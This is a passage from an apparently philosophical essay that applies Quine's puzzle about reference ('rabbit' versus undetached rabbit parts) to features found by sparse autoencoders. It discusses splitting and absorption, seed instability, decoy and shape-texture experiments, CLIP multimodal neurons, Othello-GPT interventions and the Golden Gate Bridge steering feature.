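Splitting would be fairly harmless if the narrower latents divided up the cases of the general one. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) gives an example from Gemma 2 2B, where one latent responds to tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another to those starting with a capital "L". A researcher who wants to detect the letter can use both.

They also found a more troublesome pattern, called absorption, in which a general latent is inactive for some of the cases it seems to cover and a more specific latent is active instead. Suppose a network has a direction r for rabbits and a perpendicular direction a for Angora rabbits, a long-haired breed. A picture of an Angora produces r + a. A dictionary with latents for r and a needs both to be active, which incurs a sparsity penalty of 2λ. If the Angora latent instead has the direction (r + a)/√2, it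 can reconstruct the activation alone with a penalty of 1.41λ, provided the rabbit latent is inactive for Angoras. The rabbit latent still activates for every other breed.

One of the Gemma latents seemed to detect tokens that start with "S". It was active for most such tokens but not for "short", although the model could spell the word and a probe could read its first letter from the activations. A latent for "short" was active instead. The experimenters set each latent to zero in turn and measured how well the model could still name the first letter. The "short" latent had by far the largest effect. When they removed the component of its direction that lay along the probe's "starts with S" direction, the effect almost disappeared. The "short" latent had therefore carried the first-letter information.

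Chanin and colleagues reproduced absorption with four artificial features. When the features occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a second, more general one, the latent for the general feature was inactive whenever both were present. They also found absorption in every language-model dictionary they tested, including hundreds of public ones. It was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries.

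### Different random seeds

An autoencoder's weights start as random numbers determined by a value called the seed. If a network had one set of features and training reliably found it, the seed would hardly matter.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained dictionaries that differed only in their seeds. They paired the latents of two dictionaries to maximise total similarity, once by comparing encoders and once by comparing decoders. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each. Only 30 per cent of latents were shared for a dictionary of about 131,000 from Llama 3 8B, compared with 42 per cent for one of about 32,000 from the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even among nine Pythia dictionaries, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one.

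Many of the latents found in only one of the two dictionaries had poor labels, but some had good ones. One activated on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label scored 0.865 out of 1. A high label score therefore doesn't show that a latent would appear again if training were repeated.

The result depends partly on the method. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with an L1 penalty than with TopK, and less overlap in larger dictionaries. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 latents on GPT-2 and compared only the decoder directions. On average, a latent had a close match in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Most latents reappeared in either nearly every dictionary or almost none. Removing the stable latents harmed reconstruction and next-token prediction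 much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable latents tended to respond to rare surface patterns such as fragments of words.

Together, however, the unstable latents occupied similar regions of activation space in each dictionary, so they were not just noise. Only the directions within those regions changed. Two people could likewise describe positions on the same floor using different directions, one measuring distances north and east and the other northeast and northwest. According to Gerasimov and colleagues, when two seeds give different latents, the latents often differ in a similar way.

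### Training for more atomic latents

Several projects from 2026 try to fix flaws in dictionaries during training. *Tree SAE* (2026) learns general and specific latents together. *C²R* (2026) attributes splitting and absorption to a loss that treats each input separately. It adds a term that compares inputs, and reports less splitting and absorption without worse reconstruction.

Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned the meta-SAE into part of the training. A small meta-SAE keeps trying to rebuild the main dictionary's directions, and the main dictionary pays a penalty for each direction w that the meta-SAE can rebuild well:

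p = exp(−‖w − ŵ‖²/σ²)

ŵ is the meta-SAE's reconstruction of w. The penalty is 1 when the two are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart, at a rate set by the constant σ². The penalty pushes the main dictionary towards directions that are not simple combinations of a few shared ones.

On GPT-2 Large, the method reduced the average tendency of latents to be active together by 7.5 per cent compared with an ordinary dictionary. It also raised the average score on a test of the latents' labels by 7.6 per cent, from 0.230 to 0.248, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. One latent in the ordinary dictionary covered "too" in both "too hot" and "me too", while the new dictionary had a separate latent for each. But labels improved for only 51.6 per cent of the matched latents, so the gain is small and uneven. Reconstruction also became slightly worse. Replacing the real activations with the new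 dictionary's version increased the language model's prediction loss by 3.1 per cent, compared with 2.5 per cent for the ordinary dictionary. Levinson describes similar results on Gemma 2 9B as showing only the direction of the effect, because training had not finished.

### What splitting shows about reference

Suppose a small dictionary contains a "rabbit" latent, and a larger one contains "rabbit ear" and "rabbit in a field" instead. Training the larger dictionary changes nothing in the network. The direction of the original latent is still there, the same inputs still activate it, and changing the activations along it still has the same effects. The original latent therefore still refers to whatever it referred to before, and the split does not show that it was really about parts of rabbits or scenes with rabbits in them. Only the researcher's choice of which directions to count as single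 features has changed. The "rabbit ear" latent also doesn't match Quine's parts reading, since a latent for visible ears should be inactive for a rabbit with hidden ears.

The same caution applies to the meta-SAE. A latent isn't necessarily about Germany just because its direction is partly a sum of "scientist" and "Germany". The word "butterfly" contains "butter" but doesn't refer to butter. A representation's parts are evidence about its content only if the network uses those parts separately.

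But splitting complicates two arguments against Quine that appeal to a speaker's internal states. Following Evans's argument, a researcher would look for a single state that handles "white" in both "white rabbit" and "white paper". In a large dictionary, these may be two different latents, just as "blue square" and "blue circle" are. This would seem to support Hookway's proposal that "white" follows different rules with different nouns, though the network may still have one direction for white, which the sparsity penalty has divided between the two latents. To find out, the researcher would have to test whether the two latents' directions share a component that later layers use.

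Wright argued for preferring contents that require fewer concepts. Applying this to networks by checking which latents are simple and which are combinations gives a ranking that depends on the dictionary. "Blue square" takes two latents in the small dictionary and one in the large dictionary, where the colour blue has no latent of its own. Unless there is a reason to prefer one dictionary, there is no fact about which vehicle is simpler, so we cannot apply Wright's argument this way.

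Absorption is more directly relevant to content. If the "rabbit" latent is inactive for Angoras, the label "rabbit" is too broad a description of when the latent is active. The network may not treat Angoras as rabbits, in which case "rabbit" is the wrong content, or it may treat them as rabbits but the dictionary has moved that information into another latent.

In the second case, the activation for an Angora is r + a, so its projection onto the rabbit direction r is 1, the same as for any other rabbit, but the encoder gives the rabbit latent a strength of 0. Researchers added this encoder afterwards and the network never runs it, so the network has not made an error. According to a correlational theory of content, the latent's strength represents "rabbit other than an Angora", whereas the projection onto r represents "rabbit". The researcher should therefore decide which of the two she is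 labelling. She can also test for absorption, as Chanin and colleagues did, by checking whether a rabbit probe works on pictures of Angoras and whether the Angora latent has its effects because its direction contains r.

### Is there one true decomposition?

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that with an unlimited dictionary, the method would return "some idealized set of features". On this view, a small dictionary merges similar features, and splitting gradually reveals the real ones. They found some support when they compared two separately trained models. The typical latent from one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. They remained agnostic about whether a model is really composed of features or features are only a convenient description.

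The answer mattered because a complete list of features might let researchers check a model for safety, for example by establishing that it will never lie. Paulo and Belrose, citing Smith, write that such hopes seem to assume there is a single, objective way to divide the network into features.

Smith criticised what he called the strong feature hypothesis, the view that a network's whole computation consists of operations on directions that each have a simple meaning. He accepted that networks represent many things as directions, but doubted that this explains everything they do. He argued that it is unclear what makes a concept simple, since "dog" could be one concept or a collection of breeds. Allowing dictionaries of unlimited size doesn't solve this, because a large enough one could have a separate latent for every input and explain nothing. Some internal variables, such as a counter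 that tracks how often a step has been repeated, may also have no meaning in terms of the input. Finally, a network may follow a rule without any direction that represents it. For example, a chess program could move its knights correctly because of the way many of its processes work together.

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) give the newest defence of a single set of features in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is a sum of at most K out of M atomic features, and prove that this description is unique under certain conditions. Under these conditions, no other dictionary that reconstructs the activations exactly can use fewer features per input, and any dictionary with fewer than M entries must sometimes use at least twice as many.

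The theorem doesn't apply to the blue square example, where only one of the nine latents had to be active for each input, so the two don't contradict each other. The theorem requires the features to occur in all combinations and with enough variation in strength, but in the example no picture is both red and blue, and blue and square always have equal strength.

The theory also predicts that as dictionaries grow, they will recover the most common atomic features first and then keep them. Peng and colleagues tested this on two embedding models, which turn texts into vectors for tasks such as search. About 70 per cent of the latents in dictionaries of around 4,000 had matches in all five larger sizes, up to 131,072. In some hierarchies, a general latent disappeared as the dictionary grew and came back when it grew further, as the theory predicts. This is good evidence that some latents are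 not just artifacts of dictionary size. But it comes from only two models of one type, and a theory of common features explains little of the rest of a network's computation, which was part of Smith's objection.

Williams and colleagues argue that splitting is a problem only if we expect one correct way to divide a network. Biologists can study an ecosystem, an animal, an organ or a cell without asking which is the true unit. They can also explain a neuron's firing by the opening and closing of channels in its membrane without denying that the neuron is real. Similarly, the best way to divide a network may depend on whether the researcher wants to control its outputs, understand how it generalises or detect deception.

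This seems right about levels of detail, but some dictionaries are still better than others. If a network processes colour separately from shape, a researcher who has only the nine combined latents will struggle to predict the effect of changing the colour alone. Williams and colleagues allow for this, since they judge a division by how well it supports prediction and intervention. Their pluralism is about vehicles, so two researchers who divide a network differently could still agree about what each direction refers to.

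A unique dictionary wouldn't settle reference either. Peng and colleagues point out that two features can't be separated if they always occur together in the data. Rabbits and undetached rabbit parts always do, so even a perfect dictionary would have no separate latents for them. Proving that its "rabbit" latent was the only possible one would not show which of the two it refers to.

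## Experiments on inputs that separate the rival readings

A researcher can test a feature's content, whichever method produced the feature, with inputs for which the rival readings predict different results. Few ordinary photographs of rabbits do this, so she usually has to make the inputs. The table lists some candidates, on the assumption that the feature signals the presence of whatever it refers to, the input gives the network enough information, and the network makes no mistakes.

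| Input | Rabbit | Undetached rabbit part | Rabbit-appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole rabbit in plain view | Active | Active | Active |
| A detached rabbit's ear on a table | Inactive | Inactive | Weak or inactive |
| A live rabbit hidden except for one ear | Active | Active | Weak or inactive |
| A lifelike wooden decoy | Inactive | Inactive | Active |
| A rabbit that has just gone behind a bush | Active | Active | Inactive |
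| The sentence "The animal in the hutch is a rabbit" | Active | Active | Inactive |
| Two rabbits, compared with one | Active for both | Active for both | Active for both |

The decoy, the bush and the sentence each separate rabbit-appearance from the other two readings. The sentence should not mention long ears or a white tail, since a feature for rabbit-appearance might respond to a description of that appearance.

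The two ear tests work best as a pair. If both photographs show the same ear from the same angle, a feature for rabbit-appearance should respond about equally to both. A feature for rabbits should be active only when the ear is still on a rabbit, as long as something else in the picture shows whether the ear is attached. The detached ear also rules out "rabbit part of any kind", a reading that is easy to confuse with Quine's but would include a rabbit's foot on a keyring.

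The columns for "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" are identical, and more rows of this kind would not change that, because a rabbit is present exactly when an undetached part of one is. The last row doesn't separate the two readings either, because a feature that only signals presence is active whether there is one rabbit or two. Rabbits and their parts do differ in number, but to use that difference the researcher would have to study how the network counts.

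### How much one decoy shows

Suppose the researcher gives each of the three readings a starting probability of 1/3. She thinks a decoy would activate a feature for rabbit-appearance with probability 0.9, and that it could mistakenly activate a feature for rabbits or one for undetached rabbit parts, each with probability 0.2. She shows the network a decoy and the feature is active. By Bayes' theorem, she multiplies each reading's starting probability by the chance of this result under that reading, then divides each product by the sum of all three, about 0.433.

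| Reading | Before | Chance of activation | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rabbit | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.15 |
| Undetached rabbit part | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.067 | 0.15 |
| Rabbit-appearance | 0.333 | 0.9 | 0.300 | 0.69 |

If the feature had stayed inactive, the probability of "rabbit-appearance" would have fallen to about 0.06, and "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit part" would have risen to 0.47 each. Those two remain equally probable whether or not the feature activates. If she had started out thinking "rabbit" six times as probable as "undetached rabbit part", that ratio would not have changed. Her preference would have to come from something other than the experiment, such as a theory of content or an argument about simplicity.

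A second decoy of a different make would raise the probability of the rabbit-appearance reading to 0.91, if the network's responses to the two decoys were independent. Another photograph of the same decoy would add very little, because whatever caused the first response would probably cause the second.

The decoy must also have a flaw that the network can detect, such as visible wood grain or a join between the head and the body. Without such a flaw, all three chances would be 0.9, and the probabilities would stay at 1/3.

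### When a response to a decoy is a mistake

The 0.2 in the calculation allows for error. A person who sees a decoy across a field may well think "rabbit", but we would not conclude that her concept applies to painted wood. The theories of content disagree about when a response counts as an error, but a researcher can test whether the response changes when the network receives better information, as the person's judgment would.

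A researcher could tell the network that the object is a decoy. In a model that takes both text and images, she might put the caption "The rabbit in this picture is a wooden decoy" before the photograph, then compare the feature's strength when the caption is "The rabbit in this picture is near a wooden fence". Both captions contain "rabbit" and "wooden", so neither word alone can explain a difference. The caption has to come first because, in most language models, the activations at one point in the input depend only on what came earlier.

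If the feature refers to rabbits, it should respond more weakly after the decoy caption, whereas a feature for the look of a rabbit should change little, because the picture looks the same. Suppose the chance of a clear fall in the response is 0.7 if the feature refers to rabbits or their undetached parts, and 0.1 if it refers to rabbit-appearance. The earlier response to the decoy had put the probability of rabbit-appearance at 0.69. If she now sees a clear fall, that probability drops to 0.24 and the other two rise to 0.38 each, so the fall outweighs the earlier response as evidence.

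If the feature's activation doesn't fall, the feature may refer to rabbit-appearance, the network may not have used the caption, or the feature may belong to an early stage of image processing that receives no text. To check whether the network used the caption, the researcher can ask it if the thing in the picture could eat a carrot. If it answers yes, it hasn't used the caption, and the feature's activation is weak evidence of what the feature refers to.

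Models seem to weigh text against images sensibly, at least in simple cases. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes an experiment in which an image and a sentence gave slightly different values for the same quantity. All six models relied more on the image in the conditions where an ideal observer would too.

The same paper tested models on images that conflicted with background knowledge by showing objects in unusual colours, such as a purple banana. On clear photographs, the models reported the colour shown 64 to 79 per cent of the time. As the experimenters gradually removed the colour from the photographs, background knowledge had more influence in five of the six models. A caption may therefore affect the network more when the decoy is blurred or distant than when it is sharp and close. But these experiments measured the models' answers, which an internal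 feature may not match.

### Shape against texture

The best-known experiments of this form set an object's shape against its texture. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, asked whether image classifiers recognise a cat by its shape or by its fur. They first removed the texture, leaving black silhouettes or outlines. The classifiers did much worse than people on these pictures, but they had learned from photographs and might have failed simply because silhouettes and outlines were unfamiliar.

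The main experiment therefore kept both cues and made them conflict. Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, a technique that repaints one image in the texture of another, to produce pictures such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They made 1,280 of these images, 80 for each of 16 categories, and used only objects and textures that all four classifiers in the study had identified correctly. People saw each image for 300 milliseconds and then chose a category. They were told that there was no right or wrong answer.

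*Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust, shape-based AI vision* (2025) gives the standard formula for shape bias:

B = N_shape / (N_shape + N_texture)

N_shape is the number of answers that match the shape, and N_texture is the number that match the texture. Answers that match neither do not count. The people's shape bias was 95.9 per cent, while the classifiers' ranged from 17.2 to 42.9 per cent. One of the classifiers, ResNet-50, scored 22.1 per cent. It gave "Indian elephant" a probability of 63.9 per cent for the cat with elephant skin, and its three most probable answers included no kind of cat.

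The training data explain much of this, because classifying the ImageNet photographs on which the networks were trained does not require much attention to shape. A network limited to patches of 9 by 9 pixels still had the right answer among its top five for 70.0 per cent of ImageNet photographs. Geirhos and colleagues replaced the texture of every ImageNet photograph with that of a randomly chosen painting, so that texture no longer predicted the category. After training on these images, the patch-based network reached only 10.0 per cent, while a ResNet-50 reached 79.0 per cent. The ResNet-50's shape bias on the conflicting images rose from 22 to 81 per cent.

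More recent work suggests that the bias towards texture persists under ordinary training but can be reduced. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) used a smaller set of conflicting images and found that standard vision networks still relied mainly on texture, and that adding language guidance during training shifted them towards shape. The 2025 paper that gives the formula obtained shape-based vision by modelling training on how human eyesight develops.

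*On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) questions whether style transfer produces separate and equally strong cues for shape and texture. It also objects that the shape-bias ratio makes very different models look alike. A model that gives 800 answers by shape and 200 by texture has a shape bias of 80 per cent, and so does one that gives 80 by shape and 20 by texture and gets everything else wrong. Geirhos and colleagues noted that many of their images seemed hard for both people and classifiers to recognise.

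The more important limitation for the rabbit feature is that shape and texture are both part of how a thing looks. A good decoy has a rabbit's shape and texture, so even a network with a shape bias of 100 per cent might respond to it. The experiments separate "rabbit-shaped" from "rabbit-textured", which are both versions of the appearance reading. They also measure the classifier's final answer, and a network that answers by texture could still have a direction for shape that its last layer hardly uses. Researchers can easily adapt the design to test features, though, by showing a network the same images and recording the strength of one direction.

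### Photographs, drawings and written words

A feature that responds to the same thing in several formats is unlikely to refer to one particular visual appearance. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found such neurons in CLIP, a model that learned to match images from the internet with their captions. One neuron in the part of CLIP that processes images responded to photographs of spiders and of Spider-Man in costume, to drawings of Spider-Man, and to pictures of the written word "spider". In an older image classifier, a neuron that detected people responded to photographs of faces but not significantly to drawings of faces or to text.

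A photograph of a spider and the printed word "spider" have almost no shape or texture in common, so this result rules out any reading on which the neuron refers to a single visual appearance. It doesn't favour "spider" or "Spider-Man", since the neuron responds to both. Goh and colleagues compare such neurons to topics, and the neuron for Donald Trump fits the comparison. They collected about 650 images that activated it to different degrees and labelled them by hand. More than 90 per cent of the images with the strongest activations were related to Trump, but photographs of his vice-president, Mike Pence, activated the neuron too, though more weakly.

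Written words can also make CLIP misclassify an image. In one example from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, writing "pizza" eight times across a photograph of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7 per cent and lowered that of "chihuahua" from 17.5 to 1.5 per cent. In a test on 1,000 photographs, adding the word "trash" changed CLIP's classification to "waste container" 95.4 per cent of the time. OpenAI reports that a finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and the string "$$$", and that activating it can make the model classify a dog as a piggy bank.

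A person who reads "pizza" on a sign doesn't conclude that there is a pizza in front of her. But CLIP learned to match images with captions, and the caption of a picture with "pizza" written on it may well mention pizza, so responding to the written word probably helped it in training. A teleological theorist could argue that the neuron is working correctly and refers to whatever a caption would be about.

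The table of predictions needs another column for this reading, which we can call "rabbit-topic". The sentence "There has never been a rabbit on this island" separates it from the others, because the topic is rabbits but no rabbit is present. A feature for the topic should be active on this sentence, while a feature that signals the presence of rabbits should be inactive.

However, a person also uses her concept of a rabbit when she thinks that there are no rabbits on the island. Chalmers distinguishes the concepts active in a system from the propositions it represents. If the concepts "kill" and "humans" are active, the system could be representing either "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans". Similarly, a feature might supply the concept "rabbit" to both positive and negative thoughts. Its activation on the sentence about the island would then not be an error, and it might still refer to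 rabbits. The table applies only to features that signal presence, so a researcher should use negative sentences to test whether a feature is of this kind before drawing conclusions from decoys.

### Eyes in pictures made of text

Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Visual Features Across Modalities*, looked for similar features in Anthropic's Claude models. They used faces drawn in ASCII art, which arranges ordinary characters into a picture, and in SVG, a code that describes shapes such as circles and curves. They removed any comments that would have identified the face or its parts. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku was active for the eyes in both kinds of drawing and for descriptions of eyes in several languages. The team describes these findings as preliminary.

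Whether a character or piece of code activated the feature depended on what came before it. An "@" activated the feature only after enough of the ASCII face had appeared, and an SVG circle did so only after a larger circle that formed the head. When the experimenters moved the code for the eyes above the code for the rest of the face, the activation disappeared. The model now reached the small circles before it had received the information that would identify them as eyes.

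The circle counts as an eye only when it belongs to a face, so comparing it with a lone circle doesn't test whether the feature distinguishes attached eyes from detached ones. That test would need a text or drawing in which an eye clearly lies on its own, such as a glass eye in a drawer. Even if the feature ignored the glass eye, the result wouldn't establish whether the feature refers to attached eyes or to the animals that have them.

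Another of their features, for mouths and lips, responded to something close to a decoy. In an SVG drawing of a dog, it was most active for the curve forming the left side of the mouth. When the team moved the curves for the mouth and tail away from the eyes in the code, it became most active for the dog's collar, a rounded red rectangle. The feature may refer to mouths, in which case it responded to the collar by mistake when the mouth was no longer in its expected place, or it may refer to mouth-like shapes near eyes, in which case the response was not a mistake. Tarng and colleagues leave open whether the collar's shape or its position caused the response. They could distinguish these causes by changing the collar to a blue triangle in the same place, and could test for a mistake by stating at the start of the code that the dog wears a red collar.

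Tests across formats mainly measure what *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* calls sensitivity, which is whether a feature responds when its supposed referent occurs. The paper's example is a Claude 3 Sonnet feature that activates for the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and images. A feature that passed only this test could still be about bridges or famous landmarks in general. Researchers also tested the feature's specificity and found that it reached its highest activations only for that bridge. For the rabbit feature, specificity tests would use hares, guinea pigs and decoys. Neither kind of test can establish whether the feature refers to rabbits or to undetached rabbit parts.

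### Features that are active away from the object

A feature is not always about what is in the regions of a picture where it is active, though researchers often colour in those regions and assume that it is. Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, found exceptions in DINOv2, a vision network trained on a huge collection of unlabelled pictures. DINOv2 divides a picture into small square patches and computes a separate list of activations for each. Fel and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 32,000 latents on these lists, with at most about eight active for a typical patch.

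They then examined which latents mattered most to a simple classifier that used DINOv2's activations to name the object in a picture. For several kinds of animal, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three latents was active across the grass or other surroundings but not on the animal itself. They call this an "Elsewhere" concept. Someone looking at the coloured regions would suspect that the classifier had learned to recognise the background, like the classifier that identified wolves by the snow around them.

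To check this, Fel and colleagues hid random parts of each picture and recorded how the latent's activation changed, using 8,000 runs of the network for each explanation. The score of a region i is the average activation over all the masks that leave it visible:

Γᵢ = E[f(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1]

Here x is the picture, m is a random mask with 1 for visible regions and 0 for hidden ones, x ⊙ m is the masked picture, and f gives the strength of the latent. Suppose each mask hides each region independently with probability ½, and the latent has strength 1 when the rabbit is visible and 0 when it is hidden. The rabbit's region then scores 1. A region of grass scores 0.5, because the rabbit is visible in half of the masks that leave the grass visible. In the real experiment, the animal was the most important region even though the latent was active elsewhere, and the activation disappeared when the animal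 was gone.

Fel and colleagues describe the feature's content as roughly "not the object, but the object exists". The experiment rules out "grass" as the content but does not separate the three readings of "rabbit", because hiding the animal removes the rabbit, its undetached parts and its appearance together. Replacing the rabbit with a decoy would remove the animal and its parts but keep the appearance.

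Dividing an image into patches does not settle whether a latent refers to rabbits or to their parts. If a latent is active on every patch that a rabbit covers, "this patch shows an undetached rabbit part" seems to describe it better than "this patch shows a rabbit", because a patch on the flank, for example, shows only part of the animal. But the latent could equally mean "this patch belongs to a rabbit", which is true of the same patches. The choice depends on how we interpret the connection between a patch and the content of its activations, much as Quine's choice between rabbits and parts depended on how the linguist translated "same".

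DINOv2 also has many latents for outlines. The 50 latents most important for dividing a picture into objects were all active along edges, such as the contours of an animal's ears or limbs. Evans argued that a speaker who understands "white rabbit" must be sensitive to how white is distributed within the boundary of one animal. A network with latents for outlines has at least some of the information this requires. Researchers could test whether a feature for white rabbits uses that information by showing the network Evans's huddle of brown rabbits with white tails.

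### What infants and young children take a word to mean

Developmental psychologists have tested a related claim of Quine's on children. He thought that children do not distinguish individual objects from stuff until they master words such as "a", "another", "same" and "two". Before that, a child's word "rabbit" would work more like "water", with no fact about where one rabbit ends and the next begins.

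Nancy Soja, Susan Carey and Elizabeth Spelke tested this with two-year-olds in *Ontological Categories Guide Young Children's Inductions of Word Meaning* (1991). An experimenter showed a child an unfamiliar solid object, such as a T-shaped copper pipe fitting, and gave it an invented name like "blicket". The child then saw a plastic fitting of the same shape and some pieces of copper, and had to say which was the blicket. Most children chose the plastic fitting. When the experimenter instead named a substance such as a gel or cream, arranged in an unusual shape, children tended to choose the same substance in a different shape.

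Children distinguished objects from stuff even if their own speech did not yet mark the difference grammatically. Soja, Carey and Spelke concluded that children have the distinction before they learn the grammar, and use it to work out what new words mean. This is good evidence against Quine's account of how children come to refer to objects.

The "blicket" experiment is much weaker evidence against the inscrutability of reference. If "blicket" meant copper, the child should have chosen the copper pieces over the plastic fitting, so the experiment excludes that reading. But if it meant "undetached part of a T-shaped fitting", the child should still have chosen the plastic fitting, because it has such parts and the loose pieces of copper do not. The test distinguishes objects from materials, and whole objects from broken ones, but a Quinean can accept all of its results.

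Studies of infants come closer to the bush and the two rabbits in the table. These studies rely on infants' tendency to look longer at things they don't expect. Philip Kellman and Spelke (1983) showed four-month-olds a rod moving from side to side behind a block, with only its two ends visible. Afterwards, the infants looked longer at two short rods with a gap between them than at one long rod, as if they had expected the ends to be connected. Karen Wynn (1992) showed five-month-olds a doll, hid it behind a screen, then placed a second doll behind the screen as they watched. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if only one doll was there.

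These results count against the reading that infants respond only to visible surfaces, because the dolls and the middle of the rod were hidden. They also suggest that infants keep track of separate bodies before they know any words for number or identity. Five-month-olds have no word for "two" that could be retranslated to fit a rival reading, as a linguist could do with a native speaker's word.

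The Quinean can reinterpret the infant's expectations instead. Perhaps the infant in Wynn's study expected undetached doll parts that belong to two different dolls. This fits the looking times just as well as "two dolls" does. Wright's objection to unneeded concepts applies here too, but the two explanations predict the same behaviour, so the objection concerns only which is simpler.

An equivalent test on a network is possible, because some networks seem to have features for number. Goh and colleagues report that CLIP has neurons that detect duplicates of the same person or thing and distinguish them by number. A researcher could show these neurons a picture of one rabbit behind a post, with an ear sticking out on either side, and a picture of two rabbits behind separate posts, each showing one ear. Both pictures show two ears, so if the neurons respond to the first as they do to one thing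 and to the second as they do to two, they are not counting visible rabbit parts. They could still be counting rabbits, or counting undetached rabbit parts by the number of animals they belong to, and no arrangement of rabbits and posts would make those two counts differ.

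## Experiments that change a feature inside the network

Harding's second criterion is that the network uses the feature. Observation alone cannot establish this, because a feature can respond to rabbits and ignore decoys without affecting anything the network does. Researchers test for use by changing the feature during a computation and comparing the output with that of an unchanged run.

### Removing, swapping and adding

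The three common methods are ablation, activation patching and steering. In each, the researcher runs the network on an input up to a chosen layer, edits the activations there and runs the remaining layers on the edited values. Suppose the layer has two units, the rabbit direction is φ = (0.6, 0.8), and the input produces the activations (2, 6). The feature's strength is then 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.

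| Method | Edit | New activations | New strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Subtract 6φ to remove the feature | (−1.6, 1.2) | 0 |
| Activation patching | Subtract 5φ to match another input, where the strength was 1 | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| Steering | Add 10φ | (8, 14) | 16 |

If ablating the feature stops the network from writing "rabbit", the network needed the feature for that output. An ablation that has no effect is harder to interpret, because later layers can sometimes compensate for the missing feature. Patching tests whether the feature carries the difference between two particular inputs. Steering tests whether the feature can produce an output that nothing in the input suggests. Steering often pushes the feature's strength far beyond its normal range, where the network's behavior may be poor evidence of how it ordinarily computes.

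Researchers can also patch whole layers. Chalmers describes how Kevin Meng and colleagues gave a language model the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" and corrupted the activations for "The Eiffel Tower", so that the model stopped answering "Paris". They then restored the original activations one place at a time to see which ones brought the answer back. Apart from the last layer before the output, certain activations in a middle layer mattered most. They retrained that layer and made the model place the tower in Rome and even advise people to fly there to see it. But the edited model did not answer "the Eiffel Tower" when asked which tower Rome has, so an edit can change several related answers without changing everything that depends on the fact. Chalmers also notes that the method seems sensitive to words, treating "cheese" and "fromage" quite separately.

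### The board inside Othello-GPT

Goldstein and Levinstein worried that a probe on Othello-GPT might compute the board position from the list of moves even if the network itself does not. The original experiments in *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) address this worry directly.

In Othello, a player places a disc so that it traps a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the network ranked an illegal move first only 0.01 per cent of the time. Li and colleagues also chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without the games that began with it. That version's error rate was only 0.02 per cent, so memory of past games can't explain the result.

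To change one square from white to black, the researchers adjusted the network's activations in small steps until the probe's reading of that square changed. The next layer partly restored the original disc, so they repeated the edit in each later layer. They then compared the network's top moves with the legal moves on the edited board, counting every illegal move and every missing legal move as an error. Over 1,000 cases, the network averaged 0.12 errors per case. If it had kept its original predictions, the average would have been 2.68.

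Another 1,000 cases used boards that no legal game can produce. With the edit, the average was even lower, at 0.06 errors, compared with 2.59 without it. This counts against the idea that the activations only identify which game the network is following, since no game leads to these boards. But the state for a square could still mean "White was the last to place or flip a disc here", which is true whenever the square holds a white disc.

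Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found that a different set of labels fits the same network better (*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, 2023). Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were correct for at most 75.0 per cent of squares, while linear probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty" reached 99.6 per cent. A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player about to move, so a black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "yours" on White's.

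Because the new labels were linear, the team could change a disc by adding a single vector at each layer. This gave 0.10 errors on average, compared with 0.12 for the older method, which used a nonlinear probe for black and white. Both labellings therefore passed the intervention test almost equally well, and the evidence for "mine" and "yours" came from other findings. If the board stays the same but the turn changes, a black disc is still black but is no longer "mine", and the values along the linear directions change with the turn. Some of the network's attention heads, which copy information from earlier positions in the input, also attended only to one player's moves.

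One could reply that the network also represents black and white, but nonlinearly. Nanda and colleagues concede that what counts as a natural feature may be "in the eye of the beholder". They imagine a network that computes gravity and has a neuron whose value is the square of a distance. The neuron could be called a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance, and the choice seems to be a matter of description.

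Late in a game, the network often reached the right moves in an earlier layer than the one where the probes could read the whole board correctly. Editing its representation of the board still changed its moves, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988 without an edit. Nanda and colleagues suggest that several circuits may produce the moves, some of which need only part of the board. An edit can therefore show that a network uses a feature, but it can't rule out that the network also uses other information.

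Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models of different kinds on Othello and report in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* that the board features were highly similar across models. This makes it less likely that the features are a quirk of one network, but it leaves open what they represent.

### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, steered Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. One of the 34 million latents in their largest sparse autoencoder was the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. They fixed this feature's strength at ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its physical form. The model answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge, rather than an AI without a body.

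Anthropic briefly let the public talk to a version of Claude with the feature amplified. In *Golden Gate Claude*, Willison asked it to suggest names for a pet pelican. It first suggested "Golden Gate", which it said would suit the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

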